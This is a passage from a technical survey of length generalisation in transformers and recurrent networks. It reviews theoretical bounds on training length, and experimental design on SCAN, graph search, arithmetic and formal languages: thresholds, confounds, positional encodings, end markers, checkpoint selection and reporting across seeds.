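Here p is the number of bits to which the network rounds its calculations, γ is the smallest non-zero gap between two of its attention scores, and L is a measure of the size of its weights. S is the number of different tokens, and ε is the tolerated error. The theorem assumes that the network's information about absolute position repeats every Δ tokens, and that its information about relative position reaches back only w tokens. It also assumes that f and g differ by at most ε on every string up to length N. The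 formula is an upper bound, so a much shorter length may be enough in practice. Doubling S multiplies the second term by 64.

A second theorem replaces agreement on every string with a small average error. It requires random strings whose tokens are drawn in the same way at every length, and its guarantee on long strings is weaker, of order √ε instead of ε. Some condition of this kind is necessary because long strings could otherwise contain symbols that never occur in short ones. Training only on strings too short to contain those symbols would not be enough, and the symbols could first appear at any length.

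The third theorem covers two-layer networks that calculate without rounding and use position information only in the first layer, where it is local. Its bound is at least (C/ε)³, where C grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. In experiments with small trained transformers, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer. This supports the general picture, though not the particular exponents.

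For some tasks, no training length is enough. In an example from Sarrof and colleagues, each action either adds a ball of some colour to a bag or removes all balls of that colour. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that is absent, a transformer can tell whether the bag contains red by counting additions and removals. If the rules allow these redundant actions, counting fails. After "add red, add red, remove red", there is one more addition than removal, but no red ball is left. The model must instead find the last action that involved red, which transformers do not learn to do reliably at every length. In the experiment, accuracy on plans of up to 200 actions stayed high when redundant actions were forbidden but declined when they were allowed.

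Their theorem gives the exact condition under which training on short examples is enough, even if longer ones contain more objects. If a task meets this condition, there is a length N₀ such that, for every m above N₀, a model selected on inputs up to length m/2 is correct on inputs up to length m. The theorem assumes that the learner chooses the simplest network that gives the right answer on every permitted input up to length m/2. The networks must have fixed-precision parameters and idealised activation functions, answer without a chain of thought, and not depend on absolute positions or on the numbers that identify objects.

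Yang and colleagues prove that the required training length cannot, in general, be calculated in advance for transformers with two or more layers. They show how to turn any polynomial equation with integer coefficients into a two-layer program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no string otherwise. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program, it could decide whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

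The theorem assumes that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length with its right answer, fits them all perfectly and knows a limit on the size of the rule. Even with these advantages, the sufficient length, which exists for each size, grows faster than any computable function. That is the worst case, and particular tasks may need only short strings. The result applies to transformers that do not round inside the attention calculation. If they round there too, a length exponential in the size of the network is always enough, and sometimes necessary. The rule about 1,024 a's is an example of when it is necessary, since a network with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's.

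These results are consistent with the bounds of Izzo and colleagues, because their two-layer networks obey a smoothness condition that the general construction breaks. Chen and colleagues (2025) had also given computable bounds for one layer and for a restricted kind of two-layer program, but Yang and colleagues show that those restricted programs cannot recognise brackets of bounded depth.

### More strings or longer strings

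The theorems so far mostly assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, but a real training set is a sample. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) studies how the number of training strings trades off against their length, and finds that lengthening the strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more.

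One of their test tasks shows why. The model has to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. No string with fewer than 15 letters can contain them all. About three in a million random strings of length 15 do, rising to about 9% at length 30 and 60% at length 50. A training set of random 15-letter strings would need hundreds of thousands of examples to include even one "yes", while a few dozen strings of length 50 would include many.

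The general argument tracks how far a string has got towards revealing a difference between the trained network and the intended rule. In the transformers that Henry and colleagues study, this progress runs through at most C stages and never goes backwards. With random strings over s symbols, each new symbol completes a stage with probability at least 1/s. The probability that a string of length K has completed all the stages is therefore at least

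a(K) = P(at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s).

With N training strings, the error rate on strings of any length from K upwards is at most B/(N·a(K)), where B depends on the sizes of the networks and the confidence required. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however large N is. At K = C, a(K) is s^(−C), so the number of training strings needed to guarantee a given error rate is proportional to s^C.

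With two symbols and ten stages, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is about 0.59. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600 and the number of tokens by a factor of about 300. Increasing the length beyond 20 helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. For a fixed budget of tokens, the best training length is roughly s × C.

The theorem assumes fixed precision, no positional encoding, and an idealised learner that picks at random among the networks that fit the training data. A similar result holds for a learner that picks any network that fits. The theorem's constants are too large to give usable numbers for real models. Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training, keeping only runs with perfect training accuracy. Longer training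 strings again greatly reduced the number of strings needed, so the trade-off does not seem to depend on the idealised learner.

### Leaving a buffer

A buffer between the training and test ranges makes the test more clearly different from training. Without one, many test examples may be only one step more complex than the hardest training examples, and high accuracy on them would be weak evidence that the model has learned a general rule. A buffer also protects against errors in c(x). If the stated depth of some problems is one or two steps too high, a test set that starts at τ + 1 will include problems whose true depth is τ or less.

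However, a buffer can hide the point where performance breaks down. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a small transformer on graph problems with a lookahead (the number of search steps needed to identify the right next node) of up to 12. It generalised to lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no further. A buffer at 13 and 14 would have hidden this generalisation, and testing only those two values would have hidden the failure at higher ones. Similarly, the copying failures described earlier appeared with names only one token longer than those in training.

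When a generator can easily produce test examples, the experimenter can avoid the problem by leaving the band out of training and testing on it separately. The main score can then cover the values above the band, while a plot of accuracy against c shows how accuracy changes within the band.

### How far to test

How far a test goes beyond the threshold is easiest to compare as a multiple of τ. Sarrof and colleagues tested up to 2τ, and Henry and colleagues tested at 5τ. The graph-search model could take only 128 tokens of input, which limited the lookahead to 20, or about 1.7τ. A range this short can show where a model fails, but it cannot show that the model generalises to several times τ.

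Yang and colleagues note that length generalisation is always partial, even in controlled experiments. They cite transformers that generalised from length 50 to 150, and others from 40 to 500, before performance declined. A single test at 2τ would have made both look fully successful. Testing at increasing multiples of τ is more informative, for example at 1.25τ, 1.5τ, 2τ, 4τ and 8τ, until accuracy falls to the level of guessing or the examples no longer fit in the model's input. If accuracy falls and then levels off, as in the experiments of Izzo and colleagues, testing further adds little.

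### Spreading examples below the threshold

Two training sets with the same τ can teach very different things. Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating directed graphs without cycles, in which the model had to choose the next node on the way to a goal:

- The naive distribution joined nodes at random. Most of its problems had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values became exponentially rarer.
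- The star distribution used star-shaped graphs like those described earlier, with the number and length of the arms varied evenly.
- The balanced distribution built graphs to have a chosen lookahead, gave every value the same share, and removed patterns that would have let a model find the answer without searching.

Three six-layer transformers were each trained on 883 million examples of one kind of graph: naive, star or balanced. The naive model had low accuracy even at lookaheads that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The star model did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The balanced model, trained on lookaheads up to 20, was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

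A failure above a threshold set on naive graphs would have been hard to interpret, because the model had not mastered the range below it. An ordinary below-threshold test could easily have missed this, since most of its problems would also have had a lookahead of 1 or 2. Experimenters therefore need to report below-threshold accuracy separately for each value of c. But balancing the training set was not enough for broad generalisation, since the model that stopped at 14 had also trained on balanced graphs.

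Sampling "uniformly" can mean giving every string the same chance or giving every length the same chance. About half of all binary strings with up to 20 digits have exactly 20, so the first method gives mostly long strings. The second method, which draws a length and then a string of that length, gives about equal numbers at each length.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compared three length schedules on modular addition, in which the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by m. The fixed schedule used only lists of the maximum length. The uniform schedule divided the training examples equally among all lengths from two numbers up to the maximum. The short-to-long schedule used all the available lists of one length before moving to the next. For each schedule, they searched for the smallest training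 set from which at least one of 15 training runs learned the task. The table shows the results for lists of up to ten numbers with m = 5.

| Model | Fixed | Uniform | Short-to-long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, writing the running totals after reading the list | 30 | 1,100 | 2.4 million |
| LSTM, giving the running total at each number | 70 | 107 | 148 |

The figure of 2.4 million is close to the total number of lists of two to nine such numbers, about 2.44 million, so the transformer had to go through practically all the shorter lists. It apparently learned to handle ten numbers only when lists of ten began to appear. Under the same schedule, another recurrent network, a dense state-space model, learned to add as many as 30 numbers from just 25 lists of at most three numbers each.

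The transformer needs the fewest examples under the fixed schedule, but it sees only one length in training. At twice the maximum training length, the transformers scored almost exactly at chance under all three schedules. This may be partly because they followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which learns a separate code for each position, so the codes beyond the training length are untrained. The schedule mattered more for recurrent networks that saw only the final answer in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, an LSTM trained only on lists of ten numbers scored 0.01 on lists of twenty, while one trained on lists spread evenly across lengths two to ten scored 0.93.

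This agrees with a 2018 result from Suzgun and colleagues, who trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, using values of n from 1 to 50. They tried a uniform distribution, a U-shaped one with many short and many long strings, one that favoured short strings and one that favoured long strings. The uniform distribution gave the best results overall. Networks trained mostly on long strings sometimes failed on short ones inside the training range. In another experiment, networks trained only on n from 50 to 100 also learned many of the shorter strings, but those trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ always failed on the shortest, abc.

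### Moving the threshold

With only one threshold, an experimenter cannot tell whether performance falls because the test items lie outside the training range or because the task becomes too hard at that point for other reasons. If the experimenter lowers τ and retrains, a decline caused by the training range should start at a lower complexity, while a decline caused by something else, such as a limit on output length, should start where it did before.

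Heckman, Meynet and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities*, using a problem from theoretical physics. Their networks guide a search for the steps that transform one graph, representing a physical theory, into another. The researchers measure complexity as D·log₁₀K, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences of D steps, where D is the number of steps between the graphs and K is the number of nodes.

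The researchers first trained the networks on problems up to a complexity of 12, and most versions of the search showed no sign of decline up to that value. They then retrained the networks only up to about 5.73 and tested them up to 18.34, or 3.2 times the new limit. This time, performance began to fall once complexity passed 5.73. Problems between 5.73 and 12 were not too hard for these networks, which had handled them well after training on that range.

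The decline started at different points for different versions. Heckman and colleagues calculated where each network-guided search became less efficient than a hand-written search rule. With a network that only estimated the distance between the graphs, this happened at 0.58 times the training limit. With two networks combined, it happened at about 1.15 times the limit, and when the search also used the hand-written rule, at 1.7 to 2.7 times, depending on the measure of efficiency. These are graph networks inside a search program, so the multiples may not carry over to language models.

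Combining steps and nodes in one measure also means that some test problems below the threshold could have more nodes than any training graph. A problem with 14 nodes and five steps has a complexity of 5.73, the same as one with nine nodes and six steps, but the second training set had no graphs with more than nine nodes. Separate thresholds on steps and nodes would show which of the two causes the decline.

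For a language model, a reasonable start would be three or four values of τ, each double the last, with the same test examples for each. If the accuracy curves line up when plotted against c, the model fails at a fixed level of complexity, and if they line up when plotted against c/τ, it fails at a fixed multiple of τ.

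## Keeping other differences out of the comparison

Other properties of the examples usually change along with complexity. The test examples may also have unfamiliar names, longer prompts or a different mix of right answers. Such a difference is a confound if it could also explain the result. Removing a confound usually means generating the data differently.

### A tree with more branches is also a longer prompt

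Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model that can find paths in trees with three branches at each node can also do so in trees with five. A tree starts from one root node and splits repeatedly. The prompt lists its edges, and the model has to write the path from the root to a named leaf, a node with no branches of its own. Each edge takes six tokens: two for the parent's name, two for the child's name, and two for an arrow and a separator.

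A tree with branching factor b and depth d has b + b² + … + b^d edges and b^d leaves. At depth 3, increasing b from 3 to 5 raises the number of edges from 39 to 155 and the prompt length from 234 tokens to 930. The number of leaves rises from 27 to 125, so a path chosen at random is right far less often. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the extra branches, the longer prompt or the lower chance of guessing correctly.

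A tree with branching factor 5 and depth 2 has 30 edges and 180 tokens, and therefore tests branching without added length. Its paths are one step shorter, so the training set should include some trees of depth 2. The opposite control puts four separate trees with branching factor 3 into one prompt, which adds length without increasing the branching factor.

| Prompt | Edges | Tokens | Leaves | Main change from training |
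|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching 3, depth 3 (training) | 39 | 234 | 27 | none |
| Branching 5, depth 3 | 155 | 930 | 125 | branching and length |
| Branching 5, depth 2 | 30 | 180 | 25 | branching |
| Four trees, branching 3, depth 3 | 156 | 936 | 108 | length |

If accuracy stays high on the small tree with five branches but falls on the four-tree prompt, length is the more likely cause. If the reverse happens, branching is more likely. If the model fails only on the large tree, the problem is the combination of length and branching.

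Another problem with this task is that every node in a tree has only one parent, so a solver can start from the leaf and look up three parents in turn without choosing between branches. For a model that works this way, a higher branching factor matters only because it makes the list longer.

Graph experiments on real models can separate dimensions in the same way. Shirai and colleagues trained on graphs with 20 to 100 nodes and at most 500 edges. One of their test sets used graphs with 140 to 160 nodes and the same edge limit, and another kept the training range of nodes but allowed up to 7,800 edges.

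### The SCAN length split

For the SCAN length split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need up to 48. The best early network scored 20.8% on this split, but the cut also removed a whole kind of command from training.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, explain why this split is unusually hard. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, repeated four times, for a total of eight actions. "Walk around left thrice" therefore takes 24 actions, which is above the training threshold, so no training command can contain it. The same is true when "jump", "look" or "run" replaces "walk", or when "right" replaces "left". About 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form.

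Under SCAN's grammar, exactly 3,144 of the 3,920 long commands contain a phrase missing from training. A network that got all of these wrong and every other long command right would score 20%, almost the same as the early result. Training includes "walk around left twice" and "turn around left thrice", so a learner could work out the missing phrase by recombining known parts, but that ability is systematicity, and the split was meant to test length.

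Newman and colleagues made ten new splits, with cut-offs from 24 to 40 actions, so that training would include the missing template. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber tested several transformers with the same cut-offs. One was a universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly; theirs also had an improved way of representing positions. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs for this model and for Newman and colleagues' LSTM. The second and third columns follow from SCAN's grammar.

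| Longest training output | Training commands with the template | Test commands without it | LSTM | Universal transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 8% | 12% |
| 25 | 200 | 6% | 26% | 71% |
| 26 | 712 | 7% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 | 1,160 | 9% | 72% | 100% |

At cut-offs of 22 and 24, the universal transformer's accuracy almost exactly matches the share of test commands without the template, as one would expect from a model that has no trouble with length but cannot handle the template. Eight examples of the phrase on its own did not help. With 712 examples, the model was right on all the longer commands, up to 48 actions.

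Raising the cut-off also brings the test closer to the training range, and at a cut-off of 40 only outputs of 48 actions remain in the test set. But the closer range can't explain a rise from 12% to 100% when the cut-off moves by only two actions. The LSTM improved less steadily, scoring 60% at a cut-off of 30 and 45% at 33, so the missing template was not its only difficulty.

### Positions the model never used in training

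A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its input. An absolute encoding gives each position its own code, and if the codes are learned, those for positions beyond the training length stay untrained, as in the GPT-2-style transformers on modular addition. Convolutional networks, which process a sequence through sliding windows, can have the same problem. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports near-zero accuracy for them on SCAN's length split and attributes this to learned position codes that do not carry over to longer sequences. The same kind of network was almost perfect on a SCAN split that withholds combinations with "turn left" from training.

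A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens, while an absolute encoding represents each token's place in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues compared the two on the SCAN splits. With absolute encodings, neither of their transformers scored above 36% at any cut-off. With relative encodings, the universal transformer scored 100% at cut-offs of 26 and above, and the standard one scored between 94% and 100% at cut-offs of 27 and above. Someone who tried only absolute encodings could have concluded that transformers cannot generalise to longer SCAN commands.

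However, no positional encoding is best for every task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared nine encodings, including two versions with no explicit position information. They trained small transformers of three sizes on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, with five runs for each of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding.

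Sinusoidal encodings, which are fixed wave-like codes, worked for looking up an item by its position. Relative encodings worked for finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what came after it. For brackets with unlimited nesting, only one of the 27 combinations generalised to the full length, and it did so in only one of its five runs. That combination used no position encoding. This shows that training can find a solution that generalises, though it rarely does.

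Experimenters can also train a model on high position numbers without long examples, by starting the numbering at a random point. A string of 20 tokens might occupy positions 1 to 20 in one example and 301 to 320 in another. *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) used such random offsets for small transformers on 137 artificial tasks. The models still showed no length generalisation on most of the tasks, so untrained positions were not the only obstacle.

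### Learning when to stop

A model that generates an answer also has to end it in the right place, usually by producing a special end marker. If no training answer is longer than 22 tokens, the model may learn to stop by position 22 whatever the command requires. It then fails on every longer answer, even if it would have continued correctly.

Newman and colleagues separated these two abilities in two ways. They blocked the end marker during testing and cut the output at the right length, which shows how good the content is when the model does not have to stop by itself. They also trained networks without any end marker and tested them with the same help. The results on SCAN differ greatly:

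| Model and cut-off | Standard test | Length supplied | Trained without end marker, length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM, 30 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Transformer, 30 | 9% | 78% | 89% |
| Transformer, 36 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer's score of zero at a cut-off of 36 came entirely from stopping in the wrong place. For the LSTM at a cut-off of 22, blocking the end marker during testing made almost no difference, but removing it from training made a large difference. Learning to predict the end had apparently changed how the network processed the rest of the sequence. Newman and colleagues found that once the end marker became the most probable token, the LSTM's internal state tended to stay where it was, and the network then repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

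A related effect appeared in LSTMs trained on two types of brackets. For strings nested up to eight deep, training lengths ran from 328 to 396 and test lengths from 3,280 to 3,960. A closing bracket counted as correctly predicted if the network gave it over 80% of the total probability it assigned to closing brackets. The score was the share predicted correctly at each distance between the opening and closing brackets, averaged over those distances. Networks trained with an end marker scored 0.68, and those trained without it scored 0.96. In the networks trained with the marker, the internal state drifted steadily with position, and on long strings it left the region that training had covered.

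Supplying the true length can also give away part of the answer. "Walk around left thrice" requires the same pair of actions 12 times. A network that keeps repeating the pair will be correct if the experimenter stops it after 24 actions, even if it hasn't learned what "thrice" means here. Newman and colleagues observed their networks completing "thrice" commands by repeating the last few actions. The LSTM's 61% at a cut-off of 22 is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the missing template.

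In an even clearer case from Cheng's results, the model has to find the most frequent symbol in a string and write it once for every symbol in the input. On inputs of 41 to 50 symbols, longer than those in training, accuracy was 0%, but it rose to 93% when Cheng supplied the length. On inputs of 91 to 100 symbols, it rose from 0% to 90%. With the length given, the model only has to choose the symbol. When Cheng asked for the symbol just once, without supplying the length, accuracy was 98% on the shorter inputs and 92% on the longer ones. On most of the other tasks, accuracy stayed near zero even with the length supplied.

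Stopping at the wrong point also explains little of the failure in translation. Newman and colleagues trained LSTMs to translate German into English on sentences of up to 10 tokens, and removed final punctuation because it could serve as a second end marker. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was about 25 on short sentences and 1.8 on longer ones. Ending each long translation at its best-scoring point raised the score only to 4.6. A network trained without an end marker scored 5.1 when its translations were ended the same way.

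If the experiment is not about output length, the easiest solution is to ask for a fixed-length answer, such as "yes", "no" or the name of one node. Otherwise, the experimenter can report the score both with and without the true length.

### Names and numbers that are new

A larger problem may require tokens that the model has never had to read or write. For example, Shirai and colleagues' training graphs had at most 100 nodes, so counting the nodes of a graph with 150 requires an answer that was never correct in training. Asking whether one node can be reached from another avoids this problem, because the answer is still "yes" or "no".

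Altabaa and colleagues show how to lengthen inputs without adding vocabulary. In their Index task, the model reads a list of symbols followed by a position number, and reports the symbol at that position. If the number could be anything up to the length of the list, a model trained on lists of up to 32 symbols would encounter position numbers such as 150 for the first time in the test.

Altabaa and colleagues therefore used only addresses 0 to 19 in both training and testing. A test list of 256 symbols contains many more symbols that are never queried, but no new addresses, so a failure cannot come from an unfamiliar address token. This makes the task narrower, because the queried symbol is always among the first 20. Success does not show that the model could find the 200th. For this reason, they did not use these results to judge theories about lookups over an ever larger range.

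The graph tasks used node names drawn at random from a fixed pool of 256, each a single token. A graph with 32 nodes uses only a few of these names, but the thousands of training graphs together include them all. The tree experiment can use the same method. Sixteen possible first tokens and sixteen possible second tokens give 256 two-token names, enough for the 156 nodes of the largest tree. If the nodes were numbered in order instead, every name above 40 would appear only in the test data. Names should also have the same number of tokens in the training and test data, because models may truncate longer names.

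### Answers that the complexity gives away

In a yes-or-no task, the share of "yes" answers can change with complexity. Suppose the question is whether every bit in a string is 1. With fair random bits, the answer is "yes" for about one in 256 strings of length 8, but for almost none of length 32. A model that always answered "no" would seem to improve with length.

Altabaa and colleagues avoided this by choosing the probability of a 1 separately for each length, so that both answers were equally common. This changes something else, because the share of 0s has to fall from about 8% at length 8 to 0.3% at length 256. Where they did not balance the answers, they corrected for the difference. If a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer at that length, they report

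(a − b) / (1 − b).

When the question is whether at least half the bits are 1, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy, b, of 64% at length 8 and 52% at length 256, because ties become rarer. Without the correction, such a model would seem to get 12 points worse as the strings got longer.

The answers must be balanced at every value of the complexity dimension, not just over the whole training set. Shirai and colleagues balanced them over the whole set, but their training data included short failed searches, so the length of a search still carried information about the answer.

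In logic problems, depth also has to be defined for statements that have no proof. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. For a provable statement, they define depth as the number of rounds of applying the rules before the statement appears. Earlier work had balanced the unprovable cases by the depth of a backward search from the statement. In random problems, this left most unprovable cases with few forward rounds, so a problem that kept producing new conclusions for many rounds was probably provable.

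Vompa and Tammet instead measured the depth of an unprovable case by the round in which the rules stop producing anything new. They then generated 50,000 training problems for each combination of depth and answer, up to depth 6.

Other clues to the answer remained, such as the tendency of provable problems to have more rules and to mention the statement in question more often. Vompa and Tammet therefore added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. To make a provable problem unprovable, they removed rules or facts until the proof failed, and added others to keep the depth and size similar. To make an unprovable problem provable, they added one rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion.

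The correlation between the number of rules and the right answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation for mentions of the statement fell from 0.431 to 0.078. On problems of depth 7 to 12 from a different generator, the pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 9 points with one training method and 2 with another. So some of the apparent difficulty of deeper problems came from clues that worked only in the training data. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complicated clues may remain.

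How an experimenter makes wrong examples also matters, because random strings alone are often too easy to reject. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained networks to accept or reject strings, with equal numbers of each and lengths sampled evenly. For the strings to be rejected, they generated half at random and made the other half by changing a few symbols in acceptable strings.

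For brackets, random strings also get easier to reject with length. A random string of ten brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets about 25% of the time, but a string of 100 does only about 8% of the time, so a model can reject more of the long strings by counting alone. Edited strings may get harder with length, because one wrong symbol is easier to miss among hundreds than among ten. Scoring random and edited strings separately would keep these opposite trends from cancelling out.

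### Longer inputs that are less regular

Even if every token is familiar, long examples may contain more unusual sequences. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, measured this by information content, −log P(X), where P(X) is the probability that the data generator produces the sequence X. In their artificial language, longer sequences had higher information content on average, and it varied more. As length increased, the simple sequences that were common in training became rare or disappeared.

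Longer sequences are more likely to contain an exception to the usual pattern, which can make a model appear to fail to generalise. Suppose each step of a sequence follows the usual pattern with probability 0.9, independently of the others. About 35% of ten-step sequences then follow it throughout, but only 0.5% of fifty-step sequences do. The whole-sequence accuracy of a model that has learned only the usual pattern would fall from 35% to 0.5%, although the model treats each step the same way at both lengths.

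Information content also affects accuracy when length stays the same. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on short sequences. It soon reached perfect accuracy on the 40% of sequences with the lowest information content, but stopped improving early on the 40% with the highest. To check for this confound, an experimenter can group the test examples by information content per token and compare accuracy across lengths within each group. The experimenter can also choose long examples with no more unusual steps than the training examples.

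### What to match, cover and report

Match these on both sides of the threshold, unless one of them is the complexity dimension itself:

- the length of the prompt and of the answer
- the number of possible answers and the share of each right answer, at every value of c
- the length of names
- the method of making wrong examples, and the share from each method
- the regularity of the sequences, measured per token

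Cover these in training:

- every template and type of rule in the test, with hundreds of examples if possible, since eight were not enough in SCAN
- every name, address and answer token
- every position up to the end of the longest test example, by means of random offsets, or else an encoding based on distance

When matching is impossible, report:

- the remaining differences, with their values on each side
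- the share of test examples that contain anything absent from training, and a separate score for the rest
- the score with the true length supplied, if the model has to decide when to stop, and whether that length gives away part of the answer
- results for at least two position encodings, if the experimenter trains the model from scratch
- the score on a control that changes only the confound, such as the prompt with four small trees

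## Training, selecting and scoring the model

Even with well-matched data, the result of a threshold split depends on how long the model trains, which of several trained models the experimenter reports, and what counts as a right answer. The score on held-out examples, which guides most of these choices in ordinary machine learning, is a poor guide here because those examples come from the training range and the experiment tests the model on examples above it.

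### Choosing between models that tie below the threshold

During training, experimenters save copies of the model called checkpoints. They usually keep the one that scores best on a validation set (examples held out for this purpose). Once the validation score reaches 100%, all later checkpoints tie, even if some compute the intended rule and others use a shortcut.

Even validation scores slightly below 100% may not show which model will generalise better to more complex problems. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) trained small transformers to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The training formulas had at most five propositions (variables that can be true or false). Two versions of the network scored 96.81% and 96.84% on a five-proposition validation set, but 85.77% and 96.19% on a ten-proposition one.

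Csordás and colleagues showed in 2021 that selecting a model by its in-range scores can greatly reduce its test accuracy. They studied COGS, a dataset in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences mostly combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Its creators had used early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving, and reported a test accuracy of 35%. When Csordás and colleagues ran the same code without early stopping, accuracy rose to 65%. They raised it to 81% by also changing how the network's inputs were scaled and some training settings. Three versions of their own model all had a validation accuracy of 100%, but their test accuracies were 62%, 78% and 80%.

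They also warn against selecting a model by its loss, the quantity that training minimises. On COGS test sentences, loss and accuracy rose together during training. The model got more sentences right, but its loss on the remaining wrong answers grew by more than its loss on the right ones fell.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score above τ would avoid these problems but invalidate the test. Luck would inflate the chosen model's score. If twenty models each have a true accuracy of 50% on long examples, and their errors are independent, the highest score on a 124-item test will be about 58% on average. More seriously, the experimenter would be using long examples to decide between the intended rule and its shortcuts, so the chosen model's score would not show what training on short examples alone produces.

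Experimenters can choose among several compromises:

- Fix the number of training steps and all other settings in advance, and report the final checkpoint of every run. This uses nothing from above τ, but the settings may be poor.
- Tune on a smaller threshold split inside the training range. With τ = 40, one could train on lengths up to 25, find the settings that work best on lengths 26 to 40, and then retrain on everything up to 40. The best settings may differ between the two thresholds.
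- Set aside a validation band above τ, such as lengths 41 to 60, and test only on longer examples. Csordás and colleagues recommend this kind of design, with a test set harder than the validation set. The experimenter should then report that the model trained on lengths up to 40 and that selection used lengths up to 60.
- Tune on one dataset and test on another that poses the same kind of generalisation problem, which Csordás and colleagues suggest for cases without a natural order of difficulty.

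Işık and Li used the ten-proposition validation set to tune their network, then tested it on new formulas that also had up to ten propositions. A test at fifteen propositions would have been stronger evidence of generalisation.

### Reporting every random seed

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different models, because a random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so that the model could work out each carry before it needed it, and labelled the digits to show which ones correspond. With a suitable position encoding, the best of ten runs scored over 98% at 100 digits, the longest extension anyone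 had reported for addition with transformers.

All ten runs were perfect on sums within the training range, and their training losses were almost equal. On 100-digit sums, some were nearly perfect while others failed almost completely. Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders, and found that changing only the data order could make a large difference. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated between checkpoints of the same run.

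The best of ten runs shows whether training can find a solution that generalises, but not how often it does. If each run has only a 20% chance of succeeding, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of ten will.

Later work reduced this variation without removing it. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. They reached 98% accuracy at 100 digits, and their accuracy varied less between seeds, though still considerably. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models learned addition with up to 16 digits alongside related tasks with up to 32. Accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable, but at 17 to 32 digits it fluctuated during training and differed greatly between five runs that used the same data with different seeds.

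*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that accuracy on long sums was bimodal across random seeds, with runs clustering into successes and failures. As networks got wider or deeper, mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Averages are misleading when some runs succeed and others fail. If six runs score 98% and four score 5%, the mean is 61%, far from the result of any run. The median of five runs jumps from failure to success when the number of successful runs goes from two to three. A plot of every run, along with the share of runs that reach a stated accuracy, avoids both problems.

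Zhou and colleagues also varied the training length, and their results show a weakness of tuning on a smaller split. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer sums at all. Models generalised to 25 digits when trained on up to 20, to 45 when trained on up to 30, and to 100 when trained on up to 40. An experimenter who tuned settings with a threshold of 10 might have found that every setting failed equally.

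### How long to train

Longer training sometimes helps. On the length test from *Compositionality decomposed*, Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 65% by training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. An October 2026 study of language models found the opposite.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. During training, they tested the models on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks, at lengths of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the weights towards zero, scores peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

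Dropout greatly reduced the decline. This technique sets a random share p of the network's internal values to zero at each training step and enlarges the rest to keep the average unchanged. Transformers usually apply it before normalisation, a step that rescales the values to a standard size. Dropout before this step distorts the scale, so the next layer receives a weaker average signal in training than in use. The signal shrinks by a factor of approximately

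(1 + κp/(1 − p))^(−1/2),

where κ is the mean square of the values exposed to dropout, divided by the mean square of everything that enters the normalisation. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the loss is about 9%. Vasylenko and colleagues applied dropout after normalisation instead, which keeps the average right.

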